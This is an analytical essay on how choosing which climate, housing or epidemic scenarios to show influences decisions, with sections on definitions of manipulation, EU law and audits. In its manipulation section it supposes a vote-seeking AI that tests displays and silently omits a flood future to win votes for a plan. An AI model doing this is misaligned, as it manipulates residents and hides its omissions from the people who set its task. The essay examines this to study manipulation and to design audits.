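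In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) reject any claim to neutrality. They say that facts and values are always entangled in research and that even words such as "risk" and "efficiency" contain judgements. They warn that researchers who hide their value assumptions can become covert advocates. They propose exploring several pathways and the side effects of each, and involving the people affected.

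In their example, a government wants to stay below 2°C as cheaply as possible, and the cheapest pathways in the models use a lot of bioenergy. But growing the crops could push up food prices, and clearing land for them could release more greenhouse gases. The government would then have to weigh food security against its other goals, and it might even reconsider the 2°C limit. On this view, people can't judge a goal properly until they have seen what it would take to reach it, so a government that refused to look at pathways would understand its own values less well.

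Modellers can also reply that carbon removal appeared in the pathways because governments set strict temperature goals. Once emissions have used up most of the carbon budget, there are few other ways to keep a pathway within it. Beck and Mahony partly support this, reporting that policymakers, especially in the European Union, were asking for a very low pathway. The EU had endorsed the 2°C limit in 1996, so the makers of RCP2.6 didn't invent that limit.

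Strict goals meant the pathways needed drastic measures, but their reliance on carbon removal rather than, for example, much lower energy use also depended on the discount rate, the cost assumptions and the options modellers had included. According to Beck and Mahony, a few scenarios reach 2°C with little or no removal, but they cost substantially more. A government that dislikes burying carbon might still prefer one of those scenarios if it saw them.

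The two sides disagree mainly about whether the IPCC has provided a good map, and less about what one should contain. Edenhofer and Kowarsch want the map to show side effects, and Beck and Mahony complain that effects on land, food and human rights were too hard to find in the IPCC's version. Beck and Mahony report that Valérie Masson-Delmotte, an IPCC co-chair, conceded that an earlier report had included carbon removal "not in a fully transparent way".

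Hausfather (2026) calculates in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that, of the scenarios published that year, the "very-low" one leads to 1.6°C of warming in 2100 and the "low-to-negative" one to 1.7°C. On a chart of temperatures, they look nearly the same. But the very-low scenario removes 655 billion tonnes of CO2 by 2150, while the low-to-negative scenario removes 2,360 billion, roughly 60 years of today's emissions. The low-to-negative scenario would also bury more CO2 than a recent estimate of the prudent limit for underground storage. People who saw only the temperatures would have little reason to care which scenario governments chose.

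### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

The highest of the RCPs, RCP8.5, caused a different dispute. Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) described it as a baseline without climate policy, at the upper end of the range. It combined fast population growth with slow technological progress and a huge expansion of coal. At the time, about nine in ten published no-policy scenarios had lower emissions, as Hausfather (2019) explains in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*.

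Keywan Riahi and colleagues called RCP8.5 "a high-emission business as usual scenario". They meant that it was high even for business as usual, but many readers took it to be what would happen if governments did nothing. Riahi told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer. The mistake was easy to make because RCP8.5 was the only one of the four RCPs without climate policy, so climate scientists who needed such a scenario had to use it. Hundreds of papers called it business as usual, and each could report its results accurately and still leave readers with the wrong idea of where the world was heading.

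Researchers also used RCP8.5 as a baseline for the other RCPs, against the advice of its developers. Richard Moss and colleagues had warned in 2010 that the RCPs rest on different assumptions about population, income and technology. If a city compares flood damage under RCP8.5 and RCP2.6, part of the difference comes from those assumptions and not from climate policy.

Criticism of RCP8.5 grew from about 2017, when Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario. In a 2020 *Nature* article, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Estimates of its likelihood varied widely. Energy experts in one survey gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance even in a world without climate policy, while a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus estimated a 35% chance that emissions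 would exceed it.

Supporters defended RCP8.5 as a stress test. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped to develop the RCPs, told Hausfather that researchers need a high-end scenario to explore what could happen, and that RCP8.5 was never meant as business as usual. Moderate emissions might have effects like those in RCP8.5 if thawing tundra releases more methane than expected or the climate turns out to be unusually sensitive. Strong warming is also easier to tell apart from natural variation in a simulation. These are good reasons to run the scenario, but they don't justify calling it business as usual.

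Others worried about how people would use the criticism. Mann (2020), a climate scientist, complained in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* that a newspaper opinion piece dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier version of Hausfather's argument. Climate scientists at the blog RealClimate were happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but didn't think this would change much.

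Five years later, in May 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which criticised government agencies for using RCP8.5 and cited scientists' warnings against presenting it as a likely outcome. According to the order, though, the agencies had used it to study a "higher" warming scenario, which is close to what its developers intended. Roger Pielke, a political scientist and longtime critic of RCP8.5, also faulted the order, writing in *What is a "Worst Case" Climate Scenario?* (2025) that its description of the scenario was perhaps not even up to a "bronze standard".

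### Choosing a new worst case

In April 2026, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) set out the next generation of climate scenarios. It said the high-end emissions in the old scenarios "have become implausible" because renewable energy is cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and recent emissions have been lower. President Trump said that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" RealClimate (2026) replied that researchers replace the scenarios in every round and had planned this replacement for years.

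The new "high" scenario assumes that governments reverse their current climate policies. Hausfather ran it and the previous highest scenario through the same simple climate model, and got 3.3°C of warming in 2100 for the new one and 4.7°C for the old one. The new scenario's emissions over the rest of the century are about half the old one's.

The new set has no baseline without climate policy. Its "medium" scenario assumes that 2025 policies stay in place and reaches 2.9°C of warming. The credit that climate policy and clean technology appear to deserve therefore depends on which older scenarios are used for comparison. They have lowered expected warming by about 1.7°C from the old worst case. But Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) argue in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the average of the old no-policy scenarios is a fairer starting point, which gives a reduction of about 0.7°C. They add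 that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

The new simulations run to 2150, whereas most earlier sets stopped in 2100. Hausfather puts the chance of more than 4°C of warming in the medium scenario at about 3% by 2100 and 25% by 2150. Hausfather and colleagues say that warming by 2150 in the high scenario roughly matches warming by 2100 under RCP8.5.

Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility is "a subjective judgment" and that futures outside their range may be possible. They asked for a top scenario that was "as high as plausible", and consulted other researchers and users in several rounds of review. Pielke objects in AEI's *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On* that nobody formally assessed how plausible that scenario was. All the scenarios assume that climate change does no damage to the economy, so that other researchers can calculate the damage separately. This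 assumption is hardest to believe in the high scenario, where the damage would be greatest.

Full climate models take so much computing power that the set of scenarios had to be small, whether people or an algorithm picked it. The developers attached no probabilities to the seven scenarios because researchers don't agree on how to estimate them. Readers may supply their own, and someone who treats all seven as equally likely will expect warming of about 2.3°C in 2100. That is 0.6°C less than under current policies, because more than half of the scenarios involve strong emissions cuts.

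### Influence without a comparison group

These histories trace influence that a short experiment can't capture. An experiment measures what one viewer does after seeing one display, but RCP8.5 spread through hundreds of papers by researchers who had no part in making it, and their readers may never have heard of the scenario. Meeting records can also establish who influenced whom at particular points. They show that the MIT model prompted the Bariloche one, and that policymakers wanted a very low pathway before the expert committee approved RCP2.6.

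We can't know how large the influence was, because we can't observe a world in which the committee chose 2.9. Small island states had campaigned for years for a limit of 1.5°C and might have secured the same words in Paris without RCP2.6. Nor do we know whether the promise of future removal made governments cut emissions more slowly. Beck and Mahony present this as a risk, and confirming it would require evidence that governments would otherwise have cut faster. Removal became central to the debate even though it still doesn't exist on the scale of the pathways.

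Well-known cases probably exaggerate a selector's power too, since people write histories of the scenarios that caused an argument and forget the ones that governments ignored. Researchers could estimate that power better by studying a larger number of less dramatic decisions. Coastal agencies, for example, must pick a scenario before deciding how high to build a sea wall. If similar agencies used different scenarios for reasons unrelated to their local risks, comparing the heights of their walls would show how much the choice mattered.

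## Where informing ends and manipulating begins

Influence is not wrong in itself. The committee that approved RCP2.6 changed which futures governments discussed, and a doctor who explains an operation may change what the patient decides. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. Manipulation is hard to tell apart from persuasion when every statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews decades of attempts to define manipulation and finds no agreement. It also warns that someone may manipulate people with purely factual information by choosing which facts to present.

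Four versions of a preview, all based on the earlier example, make the main definitions easier to compare. In that example, plan A gains residents 10 points in three of four equally likely futures and loses them 20 in the fourth, when there is a flood. Plan B gains them 3 points in all four.

- The honest designer wants to be fair, but has always lived on busy streets and never thinks to simulate noise.
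- The missing flood is the work of a designer who favours plan A, has simulated all four futures, and deliberately drops the one with the flood.
- The vivid film shows all four futures at equal length, and in the flood, water pours into a child's bedroom.
- The vote-seeking AI tries thousands of displays on simulated residents and publishes the one that wins the most votes for plan A.

### Influence that people can't see

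Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. People who know that someone is trying to steer them can take that into account, so the decision is still theirs. Otherwise they may carry out somebody else's plan while thinking it is their own. The definition doesn't require falsehood, so it fits the missing flood well. Residents who knew something had been left out could ask what it was.

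Critics ask how much people have to know, since no viewer could name every psychological effect of a preview. Defenders can answer that people only need to be roughly right about why they are seeing something. Residents who watch an official preview will probably assume that its makers tried to cover the important futures. If the council left one out to win the vote, that assumption is false and the influence is hidden.

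The standard counterexample is open manipulation. People who nag, sulk or lay on guilt seldom hide what they want, but these tactics still work. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) adds cases such as redrawing electoral districts, which seems no less manipulative when a party does it openly. Noggle distinguishes between changing people's minds and changing their situation. Leaving out the flood changes minds. A council that simulates only two plans and allows only simulated plans on the ballot changes the situation. Residents may know that the office conversions are missing, but they still can't vote for them.

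Even the honest designer doesn't know about their own bias, so it is about as hidden as an influence can be. Most people still wouldn't call it manipulation. Defenders of the definition can agree, because nobody meant to hide the bias, but then the definition depends on the designer's intentions as well as on what residents can see.

### Influence that weakens reasoning

Other scholars focus on how the influence affects people's reasoning. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection. The word "sufficiently" makes this a matter of degree. Suppose officials warn that people who ignore their advice will triple their risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The warning is true, but Sunstein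 thinks it can count as mild manipulation, because officials seem to have chosen the more frightening wording. He is less worried about telling people what they would lose by wasting energy instead of what they would gain by saving it, because they can still work out the overall effect.

The missing flood is a problem for this view, since residents may reason carefully about the other three futures. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, makes a similar point about nudges, which steer people by changing how options appear without removing any. People can reason well while being nudged, and the designer can rely on that reasoning to lead them to the designer's own ends. Sunstein could reply that nobody can reflect sufficiently without a fact as important as the flood. That seems right, but it means we have to judge which facts residents received as well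 as how they reasoned.

Some judgements don't involve reflection, and needn't. People don't deduce that a street looks pleasant, for example. Sunstein admits that such judgements complicate the definition and credits the point to the philosopher Anne Barnhill, who takes it up in a commentary on the article (Barnhill 2016). If a selector shows the compact plan at noon in June and the edge plan on a wet evening in November, this distorts people's responses, even though those responses were never going to be deliberate.

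An earlier definition by Barnhill covers this case. It defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals for such states, usually in a way that is bad for the person. If residents don't know about the flood, their beliefs fall short however carefully they think. Sunstein objects that this definition leaves out manipulation that benefits people, such as when a dealer manipulates you into buying a car you end up enjoying. Similarly, a council might leave out a future to win approval for a plan that is in fact the best one, and residents could still complain about how the council won that approval.

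On some stricter versions of this view, any appeal to emotion bypasses reason, so the vivid film would be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a serious problem for such versions, since graphic warnings about texting while driving don't seem manipulative even when they tell drivers nothing new. Someone who has watched water come into a bedroom may also understand a flood better than someone who reads "−20 points".

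### Leading people astray by one's own standards

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation as trying to move someone away from the ideals for states of mind, as the manipulator understands them. These ideals include believing what is true, paying attention to what is relevant, and having emotions that suit the situation. A manipulator might, for example, draw attention to what they think is irrelevant, or away from what they think is relevant. Noggle models this account on lying, which also depends on what the speaker believes, so a lie is still a lie even if what was said turns out to be true.

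The definition covers omission, as in Noggle's case of a charity that doesn't mention how much of the donated money goes to large salaries. The designer who leaves out the flood does the same thing. The maker of the vivid film isn't manipulating anyone, as long as the aim is for residents to take the flood as seriously as it deserves.

In the salience model described earlier, leaving out the flood distorts residents' judgement more than showing it does. Residents who see the flood give it a weight of 32% instead of 25%, which is 7 points too high, while those who never hear of it give it no weight, which is 25 points too low. A designer might say that the omission protects people from overreacting to disasters, but one who knows these figures can't sincerely claim to be bringing them closer to the truth.

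Paltering is misleading people with true statements. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, gives the example of a seller who emphasises that a house has needed no repairs for ten years, although it will clearly need plenty in the next six months. A preview of the edge plan could palter by including the statement that the new sewers will need no replacement before 2045, if the city will have to replace them in the 2060s. This goes further than omission, because the speaker uses a true statement to suggest a false one.

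In 2017, Todd Rogers and colleagues studied paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, in negotiations. Palterers tended to defend themselves by saying their statements were true, while the people they misled cared about the false impression. People judged paltering especially harshly when it answered a direct question. By that standard, it is worse for an AI guide to palter when residents ask about sewers than for a film to include the same misleading statements unprompted.

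The usual objection to Noggle's account is that sincere people with bad views don't count as manipulators. For example, a racist who thinks that racial fear is appropriate doesn't manipulate anyone by stirring it up. Noggle accepts this and replies that we can condemn such a person for other reasons, perhaps more strongly. An uncomfortable implication is that a planner who honestly believes that flood risk is a distraction from the housing shortage can leave the flood out of a preview without manipulating anyone, even though residents see the same display as before. Whether they were manipulated depends on what the planner believed, which is very hard to find out.

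### An AI that looks for whatever works

The vote-seeking AI may well publish the display without the flood, because that display wins the most votes for plan A. But nobody decided to hide the flood. The AI can leave it out without having any opinion about what residents ought to know, and the people who gave it the task may never learn which futures it dropped.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm much like this one and sets out several possible answers. We could decide that manipulation doesn't require intention, that it does and the algorithm therefore doesn't manipulate, or that the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense. Another answer comes from the philosopher Michael Klenk, who thinks manipulators are people who don't care whether their influence reveals reasons to those they influence. A search for votes fits this description because it would drop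 the flood for a supporter of plan A and feature it for an opponent, regardless of the flood's relevance. We could also hold the designers responsible if they didn't take enough care to prevent this.

| Account | Honest designer | Missing flood | Vivid film | Vote-seeking AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | no | yes, if residents don't know | no | yes, if someone keeps the method secret |
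| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | no | probably | borderline | depends on the display |
| Falling short of ideals (Barnhill) | possibly | yes | no, if it gives the flood its proper weight | depends on the display |
| Leading astray on purpose (Noggle) | no | yes, if the designer thinks the flood is relevant | no | not the AI, but perhaps its owner |
| Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) | no, unless negligent | yes | no | yes |

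The accounts mostly agree about the missing flood and the vivid film. Klenk's account is the clearest about the AI and is also easier to apply, because a system's instructions are easier to check than a designer's beliefs.

### If no preview is neutral, can anyone be blamed?

A selector accused of slanting a preview can answer that every preview has a slant, because somebody has to choose the baseline, the end date and the order of the plans, and each choice has some effect. Doctors have the same problem when they describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, since even if they give both, one has to come first. It seems unfair to blame people for what they can't avoid. The selector can also argue that if every selection influences people anyway, it might as well be the one that leads them to the better plan.

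The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway train. Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers on his way to a job interview, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, the council has to put one of the plans first, but it doesn't have to choose the order that wins the most votes.

This reply shows that a selector can do wrong even where some influence is unavoidable. It doesn't tell a well-meaning selector what to do. That requires a standard that previews can come closer to or further from, and the flood example suggests that there is one. There are at least three reasonable answers to how much of the display should be about the flood:

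- 25%, because that is its probability;
- 40%, because it accounts for 5 of the 12.5 points that plan A's average gains and losses add up to;
- 52%, because it accounts for 23 of the 44 points by which the two plans differ across the four futures.

No selection of futures can be perfectly neutral, because nobody can prove that one is correct, but some selections are worse than others. A display that spends a third of its time on the flood is within the reasonable range, while displays that spend none or nine tenths of their time on it are far outside.

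A critic could still ask who decided that those three answers were the reasonable ones. A resident who only wants the neighbourhood to stay as it is might reject all of them. This objection is stronger for measures than for futures, because rent, noise and emissions have no common unit. But some comparisons don't need a complete standard. If two equally clear displays differ only in that one omits a future most residents would want to see, the one that omits it is worse. Noggle points out, however, that people can also manipulate others by flooding them with irrelevant facts, so publishing all 20,000 runs isn't automatically more honest than showing four.

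The news, campaign leaflets and memories of last winter also steer people who never see a preview. Suppose a resident who has never seen a flood puts its probability at 5% and therefore values plan A at 8.5 points. A slanted preview that raises the estimate to 15% would lower that value to 5.5, much closer to the correct 2.5. The resident would be better informed but would still prefer plan A, whereas an accurate preview would have led them to plan B. A selector can fairly claim that the slanted preview was better than nothing, but that doesn't excuse the slant if a fair preview would have cost the same.

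A preview also differs from news and memory. An official preview may have no rival, and its makers can adjust it to their audience, whereas rival leaflets pull readers in different directions and nobody arranges the weather to favor a plan. Sunstein adds that what we should expect of people depends on their roles. Everyone knows that an advertisement is meant to sell something, but governments owe their citizens more. A film that left out the flood would be ordinary advertising on a developer's website and much worse on the city's referendum page.

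### When the preview changes what people want

So far, the residents have had fixed values and needed facts. The problem gets harder if seeing a future changes what they care about. Suppose the compact plan scores 8 for contact with neighbours and 3 for quiet, while the edge plan scores 3 for contact and 8 for quiet. A resident who values contact and quiet equally is undecided, because each plan gets 5.5 points. If a film about a friendly tram stop raises the weight of contact to 60%, the compact plan wins by 6 to 5. A film about an evening in a garden would have raised the weight of quiet to 60%, and the edge plan would have won by the same margin.

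Either way, the resident can look back and approve of the film, because it drew attention to what now seems most important. The resident's earlier values can't settle which film was right because they were evenly balanced, and the later values can't because each film produced values that support it. *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* offers a test for ordinary cases: making a fact more salient is manipulative if its salience becomes disproportionate to its true relevance. But how relevant quiet is to a housing plan depends partly on how much the resident values quiet, and the film changes that.

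The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people things they couldn't have known beforehand and may also change what they want. People therefore can't fully evaluate in advance whether to choose such an experience. A ten-minute film previewing a neighbourhood's future might change what residents want without teaching them what they would learn from living there for twenty years.

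*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) applies this work to AI. It takes the word "opting" from Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for choices that transform a person, are hard to reverse, and leave the person aware of the life not taken. Ji argues that AI systems can preserve the appearance of such a choice while determining which futures seem desirable and within reach. One example is a student who chooses computer science because AI makes the degree look valuable, while AI is also automating the entry-level jobs the degree used to lead to. Most safeguards come too late to help. A right to learn how to reverse a loan rejection, for instance, assumes that the applicant already wants the loan.

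Ji's proposed duties for AI systems include stating what they can't know, which values they presuppose and which futures they make less visible. Ji also wants institutions to keep records of the assumptions behind a recommendation and give people second chances if it turns out badly. These are sensible duties for a selector, but Ji argues for them philosophically and doesn't measure how often AI narrows people's choices. The duty to name less visible futures also needs a limit, because any preview leaves out endlessly many futures.

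People can change their values without being manipulated, as when a good teacher helps someone learn to love music. Agnes Callard, whose work Ji draws on, argues that people often work towards values they only partly understand at first. In the experiment proposed earlier, the repeated votes could include questions about residents' values. If the film residents saw first still affects what they care about a month after they have seen both, somebody else's choice has shaped their values, and that is a good reason to prefer plans the city can later reverse.

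### What European law forbids

Laws against fraud and threats are common, but laws against manipulation as such are rare. Sunstein explains that manipulation is everywhere, comes in many degrees and often does little harm, so the burden of policing it would usually outweigh the benefit. The European Union's AI Act is an exception. Since February 2025, its Article 5(1)(a) has banned some manipulative AI systems, with fines for companies of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides to what extent public authorities can be fined.

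A preview falls under the ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It comes from an AI system, so a slanted spreadsheet is exempt.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
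- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information, which could include a set of true futures that gives a false impression. They also say a system can fall under the ban even if nobody meant it to manipulate, for example because it learned manipulative techniques in training. The vote-seeking AI therefore isn't exempt just because no person chose to leave out the flood.

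Most slanted previews would still be legal under this article. The honest designer and the maker of the vivid film use no forbidden technique. Leaving out the flood might meet every condition if people lose their homes as a result, but a regulator would have to show that the preview changed the decision, which is difficult when thousands of people vote. A slant that only makes rent look a few points lower, or makes growth seem more important than equality, may not cause the significant harm the Act requires, which is mainly harm to health or finances. The article does not clearly count an unfair vote as a harm in itself.

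Another part of the Act classes AI systems as high-risk if their intended use is to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. The Act doesn't ban these systems, but it imposes duties such as risk management and record-keeping. A council would probably say that its preview is meant to inform voters and so isn't high-risk under this rule.

### Tests that a selector could apply

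Selectors and the public need a practical test, and the best-known one is whether residents would still make the same choice if they were told exactly what the selector left out and why. Leaving out the flood fails this test, because residents who compare averages switch to plan B once they know about it. The vivid film would probably pass. For the vote-seeking AI, the council would have to disclose that the display was chosen because it won the most votes, which few councils would want to do.

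The test needs a comparison group, because any warning about an omission might make residents doubt the preview. Researchers could tell some residents that the preview omitted a flood, and others that it omitted a future with slightly different street trees. If votes change only in the first group, omitting the flood mattered.

A preview that passes the test may still be manipulative. Sunstein argues that disclosing manipulation doesn't justify it, though people can consent to it. Disclosure also doesn't help residents who know about the office conversions but can't vote for them. The tram film and the garden film would both pass the test, because each leaves the resident with values that support the choice.

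A selector can catch some of these problems by imagining the results reversed. Would the council still end the display in 2045 if the large repair bills came due in the 2060s under the plan it likes? Would it still put only two plans on the ballot if its favourite were left out? If the answer to either question is no, the council is choosing its rules for the results they produce. This test depends on the council's honesty, and it can't catch a bias the council doesn't know it has.

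The most useful question to ask about an AI system is what its developers reward it for. If they reward it for approval, it will leave out the flood whenever doing so wins votes. They could instead reward it when residents, after watching, can correctly say how often each plan does well across all the runs and how badly it can go wrong. That reward would encourage the system to show the flood. The developers would still have to decide which questions to ask residents, and if none were about noise, the reward would not encourage the system to show noise.

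## Audits and disclosure: checking what was left out

Someone has to identify what a preview left out before anyone can ask whether residents would still choose the same plan if they knew about it. An auditor can look for errors by comparing each statement with the records, but looking for omissions also requires a reference set, a list of the futures and measures the selector could have shown. No such list is ever complete, and whoever writes it takes over some of the selector's power.

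### Where a list exists

American drug regulation comes close to providing a complete record of trials, including those the journals left out. Companies must register every trial they intend to use for a drug's approval with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before anybody knows the results. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* follows 105 trials of antidepressants from the FDA's files into the medical journals. The FDA considered 53 trials positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials but only 25 of the others, and ten of those 25 looked positive in print because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. A doctor who read every article would have counted 62 successes in 77 trials, or 81%, when the true rate across all 105 trials was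 50%.

Language models are bad at noticing omissions, though a list of what to look for helps. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested models that check AI-written medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. They gave the models pairs of notes that differed in one flaw. When the flaw was something added or altered, the models scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time. When the flaw was a missing fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Rewording the question hardly helped. Having a model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help, but the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

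The closest thing to a transcript for a preview is a log of everything the simulator has run. An auditor can use the log to find futures that the selector simulated but didn't show, though not futures that nobody simulated, such as the one where the city converts its empty offices.

### A worked audit

An audit of a preview could have five steps:

1. The simulator automatically records every run, including abandoned ones, with its settings, its results and the name of whoever ordered it. Someone other than the selector keeps a copy.
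2. The auditor compares the runs on display with the rest.
3. The auditor varies the assumptions and the measures, first one at a time and then together.
4. The auditor reports how often the ranking of the options flips.
5. A team that is independent of the commissioner repeats the work.

Suppose that, according to the council's preview, the compact plan would save a typical household money in 2045 compared with the edge plan. The preview shows four futures, but the log contains eight, which combine three changes to the council's central assumptions. Fewer people might move to the city, which would leave less pressure on rents for the compact plan to relieve. Building costs might rise, especially for tall buildings. And more people might work from home, so living near a tram would save them less.

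| Changes to the central assumptions | Monthly saving under the compact plan | On display? |
|---|---|---|
| none | €40 | yes |
| fewer newcomers | €20 | yes |
| higher building costs | €15 | yes |
| more work from home | €10 | yes |
| fewer newcomers, higher building costs | −€5 | no |
| fewer newcomers, more work from home | −€10 | no |
| higher building costs, more work from home | −€15 | no |
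| all three | −€35 | no |

The compact plan saves an average of about €21 in the displayed futures and loses an average of about €16 in the others. Over all eight, it saves an average of €2.50. The preview leaves out every future in which the edge plan is cheaper, but the council may not have intended this. It may have started from a central case and changed one assumption at a time, as many modellers do. No single change reverses the ranking, but any two together do. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) compares this method to testing a scaffold by shaking one of its stairs at a time.

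The share of futures in which the ranking flips can differ from the probability that it flips. The edge plan is cheaper in four of the eight futures, but if each change has a one-in-five chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance that at least two happen and make it cheaper is about 10%. The flip rate also depends on the reference set. If the auditor adds the possibility of high fuel prices, which would raise the compact plan's saving by €30 whatever else happens because people on the outskirts drive more, there are 16 futures, and the edge plan is cheaper in five of them, or 31%. An auditor who likes the compact plan can therefore make it look more reliable by adding an assumption that helps it. To prevent this, the auditor should publish the reference set before seeing any results.

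The choice of measures causes a similar problem. Suppose the compact plan has shorter journeys in all eight original futures and the edge plan has bigger gardens in all eight. With household costs included, there are 24 comparisons, and the compact plan wins 12. If the auditor adds emissions and the compact plan's are lower in every future, it wins 20 out of 32. The total depends on which measures the auditor counts, so it is better to report each measure separately.

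The second team's results show how much of the pattern is noise. If repeated runs with the same settings typically differ by €12, three of the eight results are too close to call. The second team should also try a different model, because the choice of model and settings can reverse the result of a simulated survey. A complete log also makes it harder to run a simulation many times and report only the preferred results.

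### A dispute over missing runs

In December 2021, British ministers were deciding whether to tighten restrictions against the Omicron variant of Covid-19. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had published gloomy scenarios. Analysts at the bank JP Morgan noticed that these scenarios assumed Omicron was as deadly as the Delta variant, although evidence from South Africa suggested milder illness. After adjusting for this, the analysts estimated that at the end of January, Covid patients would fill only 33% as many hospital beds as at the peak a year earlier, which hospitals could manage without further restrictions. In *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee*, the journalist Nelson describes asking the chairman, Graham Medley, why the modellers hadn't presented such a scenario. Medley replied, "We generally model what we are asked to model",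 and added that decision-makers are generally interested only in situations where they have to decide something.

Medley later told MPs, however, that modelling from 13 December, five days before the Twitter exchange, had included much lower severity (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks*, 2022). Slides from LSHTM also include runs in which Omicron's basic severity is 70% of Delta's. With a public log, anyone could have checked within minutes which runs existed. People could still have disagreed about how prominent the mild ones should have been, and Medley's committee deliberately attached no probabilities to its scenarios.

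The committee had given a range of 600 to 6,000 deaths a day at the peak under the measures already in force. According to one of the MPs, the actual peak was about 285. Medley attributed the gap partly to changes in people's behaviour and to a shorter interval between one infection and the next. One bad forecast doesn't prove the modellers were biased. Medley argued that the worst failure would have been not warning the government how bad things could get. But a committee that works on this principle has a reason to favour pessimistic scenarios, and people who see its scenarios should know that.

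### Assumptions that never vary

A log also can't reveal the importance of something that is the same in every run. All eight housing futures end in 2045, for example, and describe a typical household. Sensitivity auditing, which Saltelli and colleagues proposed, looks for such choices. It builds on sensitivity analysis, in which modellers measure how much each uncertain input affects the result, but it examines the whole process of making and using a model. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, give the current checklist, which amounts to this:

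1. Check whether the mathematics is there to inform people or to impress them.
2. Hunt for assumptions, especially unstated ones.
3. Look for uncertainty that the modellers have played down or exaggerated.
4. Find the assumptions that matter most before critics do.
5. Make the model open and understandable.
6. Ask whether it answers the right question, and who might lose from the answer.
7. Analyse the uncertainty thoroughly, which includes varying the inputs together.

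Saltelli and colleagues describe an audit of a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, on top of about 110. The reviewers found 35 assumptions behind the estimate, not all of them stated in the report. They ranked the assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all as the most important, and the ministry had asked the researchers to assume it. The most influential assumptions tended to have the weakest support. Many of the worst came from earlier studies in other fields, so an auditor who checked only the researchers' own calculations would have missed them.

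Lo Piano and colleagues apply the checklist to PISA, the international test that ranks countries by the skills of their 15-year-olds. Its organisers publish a margin of error for each country's score, but this doesn't cover the effect of excluding some pupils, such as recent immigrants. A fuller analysis might show only that a country ranks somewhere between fifth and twentieth. Applying the sixth rule leads to a more basic objection, that the test treats education mainly as a means to economic growth.

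Sensitivity auditing does not give a preview a pass-or-fail score, and different auditors will find different assumptions. It is most useful for deciding what to vary in the numerical audit. In the housing example, it would probably lead the auditor to rerun the simulation with an end date of 2070.

### Registering a plan and naming its authors

Requirements to register clinical trials in advance date from 2005, and a 2007 American law made companies report the results of many of them. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that journals reported 7 of 15 negative trials of newer antidepressants (47%) in a way that agreed with the FDA, compared with 11% for older antidepressants. The other eight still went unpublished or appeared in a misleading form. The new rules may not explain all of the improvement,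 because the newer trials were also about three times as large and only 15 were negative.

A simulation is harder to preregister than a trial, because a council could run it many times first and then register its favourite scenarios. Preregistration works only if runs are logged automatically, or if whoever chooses the scenarios can't yet know which rules would help their side, as with the Dutch planning bureau.

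In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) want the official record to state who commissioned a simulation, who chose its scenarios, who validated it and what it can't capture. They want this record partly because, under American discrimination law, people challenging a policy need to trace it to a decision by somebody identifiable, which they can't do if nobody recorded who chose the scenarios. They also argue that the commissioner shouldn't control the validation, and that people affected by the policy should have a formal way to contest both the simulation and its use.

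They also ask developers to publish "simulation development and deployment reports" explaining who built a simulation, whom they consulted, how they tested it and how people should interpret it. Developers would update these reports with successes and failures in use. The other preconditions are that affected communities help design the simulations, and that nobody presents simulations of marginalised groups as neutral findings, since the historical data reflect past discrimination.

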